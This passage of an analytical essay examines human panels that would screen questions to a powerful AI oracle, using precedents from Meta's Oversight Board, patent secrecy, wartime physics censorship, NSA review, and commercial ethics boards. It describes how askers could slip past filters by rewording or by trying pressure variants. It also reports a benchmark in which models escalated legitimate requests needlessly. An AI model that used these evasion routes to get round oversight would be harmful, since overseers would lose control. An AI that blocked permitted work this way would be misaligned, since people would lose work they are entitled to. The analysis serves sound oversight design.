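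A question panel would learn much less from a clean record. A laboratory worker who caught an engineered infection would probably have gone to a doctor, but an answer could cause harm years later in another country without anybody tracing it to the oracle. The record would also have to be very long. If n answers of some class have caused no harm, the panel can be 95% confident only that the true rate of harm is below about 3/n. To show that a class causes harm less than once in a million answers, the panel would need about three million harmless answers, which would take nearly 3,000 years to collect at 20 a week.

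The panel would therefore need another reason to exempt a class of questions, such as the answers already being in any good library. Even then, askers would learn to phrase their questions to fit the exemption. Disguising a question about poisons as one about solvents is easier than passing off an experiment on mouse DNA as one on yeast, which a colleague could discover by looking in the freezer.

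### Deciding a few cases that settle many

Meta's Oversight Board shows another way for a small committee to influence a very large system. The company created and funds the board, which hears appeals over posts on Facebook and Instagram. In 2022, users sent it nearly 1.3 million appeals, and it published 12 full decisions, about one for every 100,000 appeals. It chose cases that were difficult or likely to affect many people.

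Meta must follow the board's decision on the post in question and, where it has the technical means, apply it to identical posts in a similar context. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's general rules, but the company may decline. Meta's software and moderators make nearly all the other decisions, so the board has its effect mainly by changing how they decide later cases.

An oracle's panel could work similarly, ruling on a few difficult questions each month and having engineers adjust the filters to match. Its rulings on questions that filters or reviewers had found hard would set useful precedents, and it would have time to consult outside experts. Publishing the rulings could be hazardous, since a careful explanation of why one question was dangerous would help people find other dangerous questions.

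The comparison with Meta is limited because nobody would appeal the approval of a dangerous question. People can see a post that Meta left up and complain about it, but someone whose dangerous question has reached the oracle already has the answer, and nobody else knows that he asked. A panel that relied on appeals would hear only from people whose questions had been blocked and who thought them harmless, and each case would give it another reason to loosen the filter.

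Timing is also a problem. The board's standard cases can take up to 90 days, during which a harmful post can spread, though removing it afterwards still does some good. If the oracle has already given someone a dangerous answer, a ruling can stop it from repeating the answer to others, but that person will still have it.

### Approving the asker instead

A committee that can't read every question might still vet everyone who asks them. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its model Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking, to selected organisations that would use it to secure their own software. One decision covers all the questions an organisation later asks. If seven reviewers each spend two hours on an applicant who then asks 1,000 questions, vetting takes about 50 seconds of one person's time per question.

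Vetting people rather than questions also changes how mistakes are distributed. Suppose ten malicious people each want to ask 1,000 dangerous questions, and a panel misses 3.3% of the dangerous questions or malicious people it reviews. If it reviews the questions independently, it will approve about 330, and each person will get about 33 answers. If it vets the people instead, the average number of dangerous answers is the same, but there is a 71% chance that all ten will be turned away. When one answer is enough to cause a disaster, vetting people is much safer.

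That comparison may overstate the case for vetting, because a malicious applicant could be harder to recognise than a dangerous question. An applicant can tell the truth about his job and lie about his plans, and a criminal can steal an approved user's account. Vetting also doesn't stop an honest immunologist from receiving an answer she did not expect, so an operator would still want some check on approved users' questions.

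### Most decisions fall to the filter

According to an early figure from Anthropic, the software filters on Claude Fable 5, its public model of the same class as Mythos Preview, affected at most 5% of sessions. With a million sessions a day, that could still mean 50,000 cases a day. At 14 hours per case, a committee would need 87,500 reviewers working eight-hour days. Such a filter is practical because it automatically reroutes these sessions to a weaker model.

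Rerouting also reduces the harm of a false alarm. If the weaker model's answer is worth 80% of the stronger one's, someone whose harmless question is flagged loses a fifth of the answer's value instead of all of it. The filter can then flag a question when the odds that it is dangerous are only a fifth of those that would justify refusing it. This works only if the weaker model can't supply the dangerous answer.

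Now suppose the flagged questions go to a panel. If the filter flags a share s of dangerous questions, and the panel wrongly approves a share m of those, the share that gets through in all is

(1 − s) + sm.

If the filter flags 95% of dangerous questions and the panel misses 3.3% of those, as our seven reviewers did when four had to object, about 8% of dangerous questions reach the oracle (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.033). Three in five of these are questions the filter missed, so no person saw them.

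A perfect panel would bring the total down only to 5%. Halving the number of dangerous questions the filter misses would bring it to 5.7% with the same panel, so money would often be better spent on the filter than on more reviewers. The operators should also decide who controls the filter's settings. An engineer who adjusts it to flag 90% of dangerous questions instead of 95%, perhaps to shorten the queue, raises the total to 13% without changing anything the panel can see.

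A filter will tend to send the panel obvious dangers and let subtle ones through unreviewed. Because the panel will receive the easier cases, it may miss fewer than 3.3% of them, and its record could look excellent throughout. Anyone who judged the whole system by that record would see only the part that worked best.

Filters also make false alarms. Suppose one in a million of 2.5 billion daily messages is dangerous, and the filter flags 95% of those and 1% of the rest. The panel would receive 2,375 dangerous messages a day along with about 25 million harmless ones, and reviewing them all would take some 44 million people. One panel clearing 20 questions a week could keep up only if the filter flagged no more than about one message in 875 million. In practice, further filters would have to decide most of the flagged cases.

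Random checks would reveal few of the filter's mistakes. In this example, the filter passes nearly 2.5 billion messages a day, of which 125 are dangerous, so reviewers would have to read about 20 million messages on average to find a dangerous one. The American government can learn something by auditing up to a quarter of scientists' statements because there are far fewer of them and mistakes are probably far more common. An oracle's operators would do better to check messages that the filter barely allowed, and to plant dangerous questions of their own to see whether it flags them.

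### Whether AI models know when to ask

A language model can read a question more carefully than a simple classifier, so it could decide which questions need a person. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) tests this kind of judgement with 600 scenarios built from real reports of aviation accidents, emergencies and similar events. In each, somebody asks the AI to do something, and it must cooperate, refuse or escalate the request to a higher authority. The three answers are correct equally often. Each scenario comes in four versions, for a total of 2,400 cases. One version is neutral, and the others add urgency, an appeal to authority or a claim that everyone else agrees.

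Eight models averaged 59% correct, compared with 33% for guessing. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 73%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 would probably do much better.

The models escalated only 3.8% of the requests they should have accepted or refused, which accounts for two to three percentage points of their 41% error rate. In nearly all their other mistakes, they either failed to escalate or confused requests they should have accepted with ones they should have refused. A panel that relied on these models would have had a short queue, partly because the models often failed to send it the cases it needed to see.

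Sheshanarayana and Magar then divided the work among copies of the model. One looked for breaches of policy, another for hidden harm, and a third for reasons to escalate to a higher authority. If they disagreed, they could read one another's assessments and revise their own, and a final copy made the decision. Average accuracy fell to 55%, and needless escalation rose to 28%.

When Gemini 2.5 Flash worked alone and chose to cooperate, it was wrong about 8% of the time. With the three specialists, that fell to about 4%, but the model escalated 56% of the requests it should have settled itself, up from 7%. An operator who cared mainly about false approvals might accept that, but only with enough people to review every request the model escalated.

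Some of the extra caution came from the way the final copy combined the opinions. Mistral Small followed a lone specialist 70% of the time when that specialist voted to escalate, but only 0.2% of the time when it voted to cooperate. This is close to letting a single objection block a question, though nobody had told the model to use such a rule. Counting the three opinions equally and taking the majority reduced needless escalation for most of the models. By contrast, Llama 3.2, the smallest model tested, followed a lone vote to cooperate 80% of the time, which would be alarming in a filter.

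All three specialists had the job of finding a reason for caution, so a differently balanced group might have behaved better. Sheshanarayana and Magar also ran each arrangement only once, and the models could not ask for more information. A real filter could ask for clarification when a question is unclear, which would settle some cases without involving a reviewer.

The wording of a request also affected the decision. A model working alone gave the same decision on all four versions of a scenario 84% of the time. With the specialists, that fell to 73%. All four versions gave the same facts, so an asker who learned which kind of pressure worked could sometimes change the decision by adding a sentence. He could also try all four, and if one got past the filter, the panel would never know about it.

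## Secrecy review of research and writing

Government secrecy reviewers often know more than the authors they review, whereas ethics boards rarely know more about a study than the people proposing it. Secrecy reviewers may know which weapons the state is developing or which codes it can break, and so recognise a danger that the author can't see. They also usually have the finished text in front of them, so their work is like reviewing an oracle's answers rather than the questions put to it. A panel approving questions would have neither advantage, so if secrecy reviewers still make serious mistakes, the panel should expect to make more.

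### Papers on uranium

In early 1939 physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium atom. If each split released enough new neutrons to split other atoms, the reaction could sustain itself and perhaps power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wanted laboratories outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, he nearly succeeded. Enrico Fermi first answered "Nuts!" but agreed to go along with a majority of his colleagues, and leading British physicists promised to help. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused, partly because an inaccurate news report suggested that Americans had already published the main result. In April the group published its estimate of how many neutrons each split releases, and scientists in Britain and Germany soon wrote to their governments about it. The Paris group's refusal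 was enough to defeat the plan, as the unilateralist's curse would predict.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had more success a year later. In the spring of 1940 he persuaded the National Research Council, an American scientific body, to set up a committee on publications, and took charge of its group on uranium. The five other members, whom Smyth names in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, included Harold Urey and Eugene Wigner. Journal editors sent Breit any paper they had doubts about. He usually mailed copies to all the members, collected their views and told the editor their decision. The group let harmless papers appear and sent sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so that the authors would get credit for being first.

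The scheme was voluntary and the government took no part in it, but Smyth reports complete cooperation. The timing helped, because France was falling to the German army as Breit wrote his letters. The physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. It also helped that nearly all important American physics papers passed through the office of John Tate, who edited the *Physical Review*. An oracle's operators would have similar control over its answers, at least until somebody built another oracle.

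The most sensitive papers did not look like instructions for a bomb. Fermi and Herbert Anderson, for example, had measured that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that ordinary carbon could be used in a reactor. Fermi kept the measurement secret only because a senior colleague asked him to. German scientists later got the measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

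Louis Turner of Princeton wrote a paper predicting that a reactor would turn common uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that could also be split. He thought the idea too speculative to do any harm, but asked Szilard before publishing. Szilard persuaded him to delay the paper, which described the easiest route to a bomb. In June, before Breit's system was fully working, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published an account of making neptunium, the first step on Turner's route. They had not noticed that their work had anything to do with fission.

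Anyone who had read Turner's unpublished paper would have seen at once why the neptunium paper mattered. The reviewers could see results that the authors had not seen, and this advantage grew with every paper they withheld. An oracle's panel could gain some of this advantage by keeping past answers, but only on subjects it had already allowed people to ask about.

Few papers needed review, because most American physicists soon joined the war effort and stopped writing for journals. According to APS News (2024), in March 1946 Tate sent the president of the American Physical Society a list of 18 letters and articles on nuclear physics that their authors had held back. A panel that could clear 20 questions a week would have needed no more than a week to review them all.

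### Patent applications

A patent application has to describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to make it, so publishing one can teach an enemy how to build a weapon. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the American government stop publication even when a private inventor has paid for all the work.

The screening has two stages. If the patent office thinks that publishing a privately owned invention "might" harm national security, it must let the defence agencies read the application. If an agency decides that publication "would" do harm, the patent office must order secrecy. The first stage has a low standard because it only sends the application on to people who know more. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* also requires everyone who reads the application at an agency to sign for it, so that there is a record of who could have leaked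 it.

In the first stage, 25 examiners screen about 600,000 applications a year and spend little more than two minutes on each, according to two unions' court filing, described in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). That comes to at least 20,000 hours a year, or 800 for each examiner. The unions wanted to show that security was a small part of the office's work, so they had reason to understate the time screening takes.

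Examiners work from a list of sensitive subjects. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) describes the 1971 edition, the latest one the public can read. It includes chemical weapons, but also solar generators, inflatable boats and any weapons system whose components produce "a unique result or results". The government has blacked out almost all of the later versions. Public lists in biology can show people how to word their applications to avoid them. A secret list doesn't, but it also gives an honest inventor of a new raft no warning.

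Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reproduces the patent office's own counts:

| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders lifted | In force at year's end | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 | 21 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 | 29 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 | 1 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 | 25 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 | 0 |

The video *Your patent sucks* gives a total of 6,543 secrecy orders for fiscal 2025, with 18 new orders on private inventors. Even in 2024, the government imposed secrecy on only about one patent application in 1,700. But it lifted 81 orders in those five years, while an average of 6,115 were in force. At that rate, the average order would last about 380 years.

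USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three types of patent secrecy orders, which differ in severity. One mainly prevents illegal export and lets the owner use the technical data widely. Another treats the application like any other classified document, and the third is a general order for other cases. An oracle's panel could use similar grades, for example by letting an asker use an answer inside one laboratory but not publish it.

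An inventor who wants an order lifted can petition the patent office, which forwards the petition to the defence agency concerned. If the agency refuses, the inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Nestor considers success unlikely, because applicants may not know why the government chose their inventions and so can't answer the objection. The patent office expects about five petitions a year and estimates that each takes three hours of a lawyer's time, or $1,341 at the average rate. That cost is hardly high enough to explain why there are so few. Most secret inventions come from the government or its contractors, who have little reason to complain, but the small number of petitions also suggests that private inventors expect to lose.

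Inventors can claim compensation from the agency that asked for the secrecy order. If they can't agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair. A House committee concluded in 1980 that this right was largely an illusion. Two inventors who sued the Air Force settled for $63,000 in 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

The best evidence on whether these orders work comes from the Second World War, when the patent office issued about 11,200 of them, covering roughly one application in 25. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, found that new technical terms in the titles of secret patents seldom appeared in other patents or in print until the war ended. Secrecy therefore seems to have kept the ideas out of public view, but it also had lasting drawbacks. Firms that received many orders moved their patenting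 into other fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Later inventors built less on patents that had been secret for a long time.

Secrecy also fails if the inventor has already told people. American law lets inventors publish first and apply for a patent up to a year later, and Nestor argues that changes in 2013 widened this gap, particularly for disclosures abroad. In 1987 the Army had a secrecy order placed on a way of proving one's identity without revealing a password. Its inventors, Adi Shamir and two colleagues in Israel, had already lectured on it in several countries, and the government soon withdrew the order.

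### Cryptography papers

The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, had little competition from universities until the 1970s, when academics invented ways for strangers to exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. Wallerstein (1982) recounts in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that in 1977 the IEEE, an engineering society, scheduled a symposium with several important papers on cryptography. An NSA employee, who said he was writing as a private citizen, wrote to warn the society that presenting such work might break the laws on exporting weapons. The speakers took legal advice and went ahead.

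The following year, at the NSA's request, the patent office put a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. His university protested publicly, and the government lifted the order within months. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for an arrangement that researchers might accept. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, formed the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose members included academics and the NSA's general counsel.

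The group recommended a voluntary system in early 1981, and *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (Denning, 1981) presented the plan to computer scientists. Authors would send papers to the NSA before publishing them. If the agency objected, it would ask the author to change or withhold the paper, and would explain its reasons as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could go to a five-member advisory committee, with two members chosen by the NSA and three by the president's science adviser from a list supplied by the National Academy of Sciences. The author could still ignore the committee's advice. Davida, also a member of the group, dissented because he thought the system unnecessary and expected it to harm research that would protect ordinary people's data.

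Some authors sent in their papers, and the agency objected to only a few. Participation faded during the 1980s without any formal decision to end the scheme. Cryptographers had their own conferences by then, much of the best work came from other countries, and companies wanted ciphers for banking and telephones. The agency had none of Breit's advantages, since there was no war, no single journal that everyone used, and no general agreement that publication was dangerous.

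The agency's position had become weak by 1989. That year it asked Xerox not to publish a paper on fast ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the company's researchers. Somebody passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer who opposed the restrictions, and he posted it on the internet.

The NSA did know more than academic researchers. When IBM designed a cipher for the government in the 1970s, its engineers discovered a powerful attack now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened the cipher against it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the method secret. Academics rediscovered it around 1990, so secrecy preserved the agency's advantage for about 15 years. During that time, outsiders could not tell whether unexplained features of the cipher made it stronger or hid a weakness that the NSA could exploit. Academics also kept designing ciphers that the method could break, because nobody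 could warn them.

Reviewers with secret knowledge often can't explain an objection properly without giving away what they know, so the author has to take their word for it. A question panel would have less to hide. Its members could tell an asker that they feared a deadly enzyme without revealing how to make one, since they wouldn't know.

### Books by former intelligence staff

People who join an American intelligence agency sign an agreement to submit certain writing for review, even after they leave. Reviewers compare the text with what they know to be classified and tell the author what to remove. The Supreme Court upheld the system in 1980, in a case against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The Court let the government take his profits, although the government did not argue that the book contained secrets.

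The CIA's reviewers handled about 1,000 pages a year in the 1970s and more than 150,000 in 2014. More people now have access to secrets, and they write articles, blogs and lectures as well as memoirs. Reviewers may have to consult every agency a text mentions, so one slow office can delay a book.

Five former officials challenged the system in 2019. One of them, Melvin Goodman, had waited 11 months for the CIA to clear a book. Another, Mark Fallon, had waited about eight months for a decision on his book about the torture of prisoners, and reviewers then demanded 113 deletions. The officials argued that the rules were too vague, set no binding deadlines, and let agencies delete embarrassing passages as well as dangerous ones.

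The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld the lower court's ruling for the government in *Edgar v. Haines* (2021). The judges concluded that the review system did not violate the plaintiffs' right to free speech, according to the Reporters Committee's *Edgar v. Haines (formerly Edgar v. Ratcliffe)*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2022. The ruling does not establish whether the deletions prevented any harm.

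An oracle's operators could use a similar agreement. Before receiving a sensitive answer, an asker would promise to submit anything he later wrote about it for review. Reviewers would then have a second chance to stop the information from spreading, and a court could punish someone who broke the promise. Because the promise would last for life, the reviewers' workload would grow with the number of people who had ever received such an answer, as the CIA's experience suggests.

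### Harmless facts that are secret together

A memoir can expose a secret without stating it. A former officer might mention in one chapter that her best source worked at a ministry with 2,000 employees. In another, she says that he studied in Leeds, as did 40 of the ministry's employees. In a third, she describes meeting him in Geneva during a week when only one of those 40 was there. No single chapter identifies him, but anyone with the ministry's records could do so by combining all three.

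American officials can classify a collection of unclassified items, a practice called classification by compilation. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, allows this if the items together reveal an association or relationship that qualifies for classification and that the individual items do not reveal.

Reviewers often start with a classification guide written by specialists in the subject. Under the guide, a ship's name and its sailing date might each be unclassified but secret together. A reviewer who finds both can delete the date and leave the rest. In an official document, each paragraph normally keeps its own unclassified label, and the document as a whole is marked secret, with a note explaining why. People can still use the paragraphs separately.

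Applying the rule to a memoir is harder. Deleting any one of the three clues would protect the officer's source, so the choice is partly arbitrary, and two reviewers may choose differently. If one removes Leeds from the book and the other removes Geneva from a magazine extract, a reader with both has all three clues. Reviewers also can't delete facts from other people's books. A strict reviewer who allowed for everything a foreign government might already know could find a reason to delete almost any detail.

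The rule works best when the reviewers already know the secret, because they can check whether each detail in the memoir points to the source. An oracle's panel would have to look for combinations of answers that revealed something nobody on the panel had thought of, as with the poisoner's twenty questions. It would also tend to block whichever question came last, even if the answers it had already released were just as important to the asker's plan.

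### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 a small American magazine, *The Progressive*, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little scientific training and no access to secret documents, had worked it out from encyclopaedias, interviews and tours of weapons factories. When the magazine asked the Department of Energy to check material for accuracy, officials replied that the article contained secret data and offered to rewrite it, but the editors refused.

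The government went to court. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen. The government also argued that the article could be dangerous even if many of its parts were public, because Morland had put them together. In March Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish. He reasoned that mistakenly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, while a mistaken ban would seriously damage free speech.

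The government revealed by suing that an amateur had got something important right. Many people have published theories about how the bomb works, and a foreign weapons designer would have had no particular reason to believe Morland's. Suppose the designer gave it a one in three chance of being broadly correct, and thought the government would sue over 90% of correct articles but only 5% of wrong ones. The lawsuit would multiply the odds that Morland was right by 18, from 1:2 to 9:1, leaving the designer 90% sure.

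Four scientists at a government laboratory complained that the officials' sworn statements in the case had given away sensitive information. Other people began trying to work out the secret for themselves. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter on the subject by another amateur, Charles Hansen. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

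Missing papers can be just as informative as published ones. TIME reported during the Second World War that the *Physical Review* was appearing once a month instead of twice because so much new research was secret. Breit's group had kept the results of fission research secret, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from Western journals. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

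A patent secrecy order reveals less, because the government sends it only to the inventor and can have him imprisoned for talking about it. An oracle's panel could also refuse questions in private, but the asker would still learn that the question may be dangerous. A malicious asker learns more from a refusal when a larger share of refused questions are dangerous. If one question in 1,000 is dangerous, that share is about a quarter for the earlier seven-member panel when refusal takes four objections, but only about 1 in 520 when it takes one.

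To hide its real objections among random refusals, the panel would have to refuse many harmless questions. If it caught every dangerous question and wanted no more than one refusal in 100 to concern a real danger, it would have to refuse 99 harmless questions for each dangerous one, or about 10% of all harmless questions. The random refusals would also have to resemble the real objections, so they would need to include harmless questions about pathogens as well as some about bridges.

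Question review does have an advantage here, because a refusal can reveal less. The Department of Energy knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, so its objection confirmed a fact. A panel that had not seen the oracle's answer could confirm only that its members were worried, which a well-informed asker might have guessed. The panel would lose that advantage if it first asked the oracle whether the answer would be dangerous and refused based on its reply.

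### Why secrecy reviewers refuse too much

Officials may lose their jobs for releasing something dangerous, but they are rarely criticised for keeping something harmless secret, because few people know what they withheld. Critics of government secrecy have long argued that this makes even honest, competent reviewers restrict too much.

Suppose that releasing a dangerous text does 1,000 times as much harm as releasing a harmless one does good. A reviewer who weighs both fairly should refuse a text if it has more than about one chance in 1,000 of being dangerous. If she bears all the blame for a dangerous release but only a hundredth of the loss from a needless refusal, she will refuse whenever the chance is above about one in 100,000. Better training wouldn't change this, since she is responding sensibly to the way her employer treats her.

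The wartime patent system made the problem worse. Staff from four agencies read each application, and Gross explains that the patent office ordered secrecy as soon as one agency recommended it. All four had to agree to lift an order. If each agency had independently objected to 10% of harmless inventions, together they would have suppressed 34% of them. If each had then independently agreed to lift an unnecessary order only half the time, about 6% of those orders would have been lifted on any one attempt. An official wrote in 1945 that the "natural tendency" was to "play it safe" and leave orders in place.

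But administrators seem to have been careful about issuing orders, at least after the first few months, and the present system restricts a tiny share of applications. The NSA objected to few of the papers that cryptographers sent it. The bias toward secrecy is clearer in how seldom officials lift an order, since somebody has to take responsibility for the release and leaving the order in place requires almost nothing.

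Biology reviewers faced similar uncertainty but hardly ever objected. Most were scientists judging other scientists' work, so they knew the value of publishing and the annoyance of being refused. Reviewers' caution may therefore depend more on who employs them than on how dangerous the material is.

At the end of the war, the agencies had 90 days to list the inventions they wanted to keep secret, and the patent office released everything else. Most of the 11,200 orders were still in force that summer. By the end of the year, fewer than 800 remained, mainly on nuclear energy. Peace had removed many of the reasons for secrecy, but officials also had to justify keeping an order rather than lifting it.

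The 1951 Act tries to do the same by making each order expire after a year unless an agency decides that the national interest still requires it. The government now lifts so few orders that renewal appears to have become routine. An expiry date does little good if the same people can extend it by signing a form. A question panel might do better to send old refusals to different reviewers and release each question unless they gave a new reason to block it. It could also publish the total number of refusals and have outsiders with security clearance check a sample, so that reviewers would have to answer for refusing harmless questions as well as for approving dangerous ones.

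### Strict control of a few subjects

In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from open research. The National Academies asked a panel led by Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, to consider what to do. The panel's 1982 report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, found that a good deal of technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but little of it through universities and scientific journals. The panel wanted the government to leave most research unrestricted and strictly control a few narrow areas.

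Under the panel's proposal, most university research would be either fully open or classified in the ordinary way. The panel allowed restrictions lighter than classification in a small grey area, but only if research met four conditions. The field had to be moving quickly from basic science to application. The technology had to have direct military uses or involve production techniques with both civil and military uses. The Soviet Union had to stand to gain a significant military benefit soon. The United States had to be the only source of the information, unless the other sources were friendly countries with equally good controls. A government agency could then ask to see a paper when the author sent it to a journal and suggest changes within 60 days, but the university would keep the right to publish.

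The argument against broad control is partly that reviewers would have too little time for each question. If seven reviewers with time for 300 questions a year tried to cover 30,000, each would have just over a minute per question, even less than patent examiners spend. Broad control would also interfere with the research that made the country stronger. People are more likely to obey a few restrictions they understand than many that seem pointless, as the NSA found with cryptographers.

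The last of the four conditions would be especially useful to an oracle's panel. Leading models are currently usually only months ahead of models that anyone can download, so the panel might often need to give a refusal an expiry date instead of making it permanent.

A serious weakness of narrow control is that someone has to know where the dangerous area ends. Breit asked editors for papers relating to fission, but McMillan and Abelson saw their neptunium paper as a study of new elements, and an editor who agreed might not have sent it to him. A list of forbidden subjects for an oracle would have the same problem with questions from neighbouring fields, particularly if the oracle found connections that no specialist had made.

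### If the reviewers had seen only the questions

The uranium cases look different when treated as questions. Someone might have asked in 1939, "How readily does carbon absorb neutrons?" If the answer had been "very readily", carbon would have been useless in a reactor, and publishing the figure would only have saved the Germans some work. In fact carbon absorbs few neutrons, and Breit's colleagues could tell that the figure was worth hiding because they had the measurement. A question panel would have had to refuse the question before knowing the answer, and the Americans would then have lacked a figure they needed.

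The American physicists of 1940 got round this by sharing the result with a small group and keeping it from everyone else, much as the biosecurity board later wanted to do with the bird flu papers. An oracle's operators would need to know whom to trust with each subject. The physicists had an unusual advantage here because most of them already knew one another.

Secrecy reviewers can also remove parts of a text, such as a date, a chemical's name or 113 passages, and let people read the rest, whereas a question panel can only approve a question, refuse it or ask for a different one. A panel that reviewed both questions and answers could, for instance, approve a question about how a disease spreads and later delete the part of the answer that explained how to make the disease spread faster.

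A text still exists after reviewers refuse it. Merkle's paper reached the internet because Xerox had copies, and Morland could have told anyone what he had worked out. If a panel refuses to let an oracle answer, however, only the question can leak, and the asker has to find the answer without the oracle's help.

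## Pressure on the committee and capture

A panel that approved questions for an oracle would make honest mistakes, as secrecy reviewers and ethics boards often have, but it would also face pressure from people who stood to gain from a particular decision. Those people might pay its members, choose what evidence they heard, hurry them or threaten them. If the pressure lasts, it can lead to capture, in which the panel serves the people it reviews or the people who appoint it. This can happen without bribery, because reviewers who depend on someone for income, information or reappointment may come to share that person's view of what is reasonable.

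### An ethics board that approved an invented device

Commercial ethics boards earn their money from the researchers whose studies they judge. Suppose a board charges $2,000 per review, and one company sends it 50 studies a year. If the board rejects one and the company takes its business elsewhere, the board loses $100,000 a year. The patients whom a bad study might injure have no say in which board reviews it.

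In 2008, investigators at GAO, the congressional auditor, tested how carefully such boards worked. They invented a company, a doctor and a product to help women heal after surgery (Kutz 2009, *Human Subjects Research*). They then chose three commercial boards that seemed to require the least paperwork and sent them the study plan. Two boards raised so many objections that the investigators gave up. A member of one called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third, Coast IRB, thought the product was "probably very safe" and approved the study by seven votes to none, after asking for a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level.

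Coast's members had accepted a false statement that the FDA had already cleared the product, although a search of the agency's public database would have shown no clearance. According to the record of a congressional hearing, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), one doctor on the board questioned the statement, but nobody asked the FDA, and he told the others that a lack of clearance would not change his recommendation. The board's chair relied on the recommendation of the doctor primarily responsible for the study and voted without reading the whole plan. When members all follow one person's recommendation, their unanimous vote is worth little more than that person's opinion.

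Coast promised speed, and its members voted within 48 hours of receiving a plan. It also sent researchers a coupon for a free first review, worth $1,300. At the hearing, Congressman Edward Markey said, citing company records, that the board had approved all 356 plans it considered over five years, with one dissent in 2,492 votes. Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, disputed the figures, which he thought covered only audited studies. If they were even roughly right, the members can't have been voting independently in any useful sense. Even if all 356 plans were harmless, seven reviewers who each mistakenly objected to 10% of them would have cast about 249 dissenting votes. The members may have settled their differences before voting, but nobody seems to have pressed the one doubt that mattered in this case.

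Coast's staff first looked into the company five months after approving the study, once Congress had asked for documents, and realised within hours that it was a sham. They could have checked earlier but had little reason to.

The investigators also set up an ethics board, whose president was a three-legged dog named Trooper. They advertised "Fast Approval!", and a real company asked the board to approve a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery. A research coordinator at the company said the low price and quick turnaround had attracted it. So careless boards can survive because some researchers prefer them.

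Three boards are too few to show how common the problem was. One of the three failed, so the true failure rate for boards of this kind could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%, and the investigators had looked for boards with light paperwork. An FDA official also pointed out that a real company would have needed the agency's permission to test such a product, though the company would have had to apply for it.

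CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation* reports that the FDA sent Coast IRB a warning letter listing five "serious violations", and that the company soon decided to close and move about 300 active trials to other review boards. Regulators could let Coast fail because other boards could take over its work. If one panel controlled access to the only oracle, closing it would stop every question, so its overseers might tolerate a good deal of misconduct before closing it.

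A simpler remedy would be to make applicants disclose earlier refusals. The FDA considered such a rule for ethics boards in 2002 and dropped it in 2006, after finding little evidence that researchers shopped around for approval. Coast's coupon mentioned that shopping around was not banned and invited researchers to compare its service with a rival's. The FDA also worried that boards would receive too many reports from one another when a study had 40 sites, and would not know how strict the other boards were. A list of past refusals would take a minute to read, and neither objection would matter much for an oracle, because it would have only a few panels.

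Commercial boards review about half of the clinical research that the FDA regulates. According to GAO, FDA staff found that these boards made up less than 5% of those the agency had chosen to inspect, and the agency now plans to visit each commercial board at least once every five years. *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight* (2026), a brief from the American philanthropy Arnold Ventures, argues that private-equity ownership can create conflicts of interest that affect reviews. Hospital boards have conflicts too, since a hospital wants the grants that its own researchers bring in. Penn Medicine describes a 2020 proposal by Holly Fernandez Lynch and Stephen Rosenfeld for non-profit boards that would be independent of research institutions but have the efficiency of commercial boards.

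### A court that usually hears one side

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides in secret whether the government may spy on particular people inside the country. The target can't know about the application, so the judges normally hear only from government lawyers. Critics have long called the court a rubber stamp because it approves more than 99% of applications.

Judges reply that the figure leaves out most of their work. The government has to submit a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a hearing. If the judge or the court's staff find a problem, government lawyers can revise the application or withdraw it before filing the final version. Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, explained to the Senate that the published approval rate covered only final applications. U.S. Department of Justice (2026) gives both counts for 2025. The government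 filed 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance, and the court approved all of them. Judges received 257 proposed applications for surveillance or physical searches, with these results:

| Result | Proposed applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Granted as proposed | 157 | 61% |
| Modified | 82 | 32% |
| Denied in part | 15 | 6% |
| Denied in full | 3 | 1% |

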